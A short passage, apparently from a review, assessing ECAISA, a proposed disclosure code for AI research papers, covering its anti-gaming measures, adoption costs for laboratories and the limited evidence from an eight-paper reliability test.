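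ECAISA includes seven measures against gaming the rules, but it would burden the first laboratories to adopt it. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, since a laboratory that discloses more than its competitors may be at a disadvantage. Journals and funders could reduce that disadvantage by applying the same requirements to everyone.

There is little evidence so far that the code would work, because nobody has tested whether papers that follow it are easier to reproduce. The test on eight papers showed only that people can apply the rules fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.79 between scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
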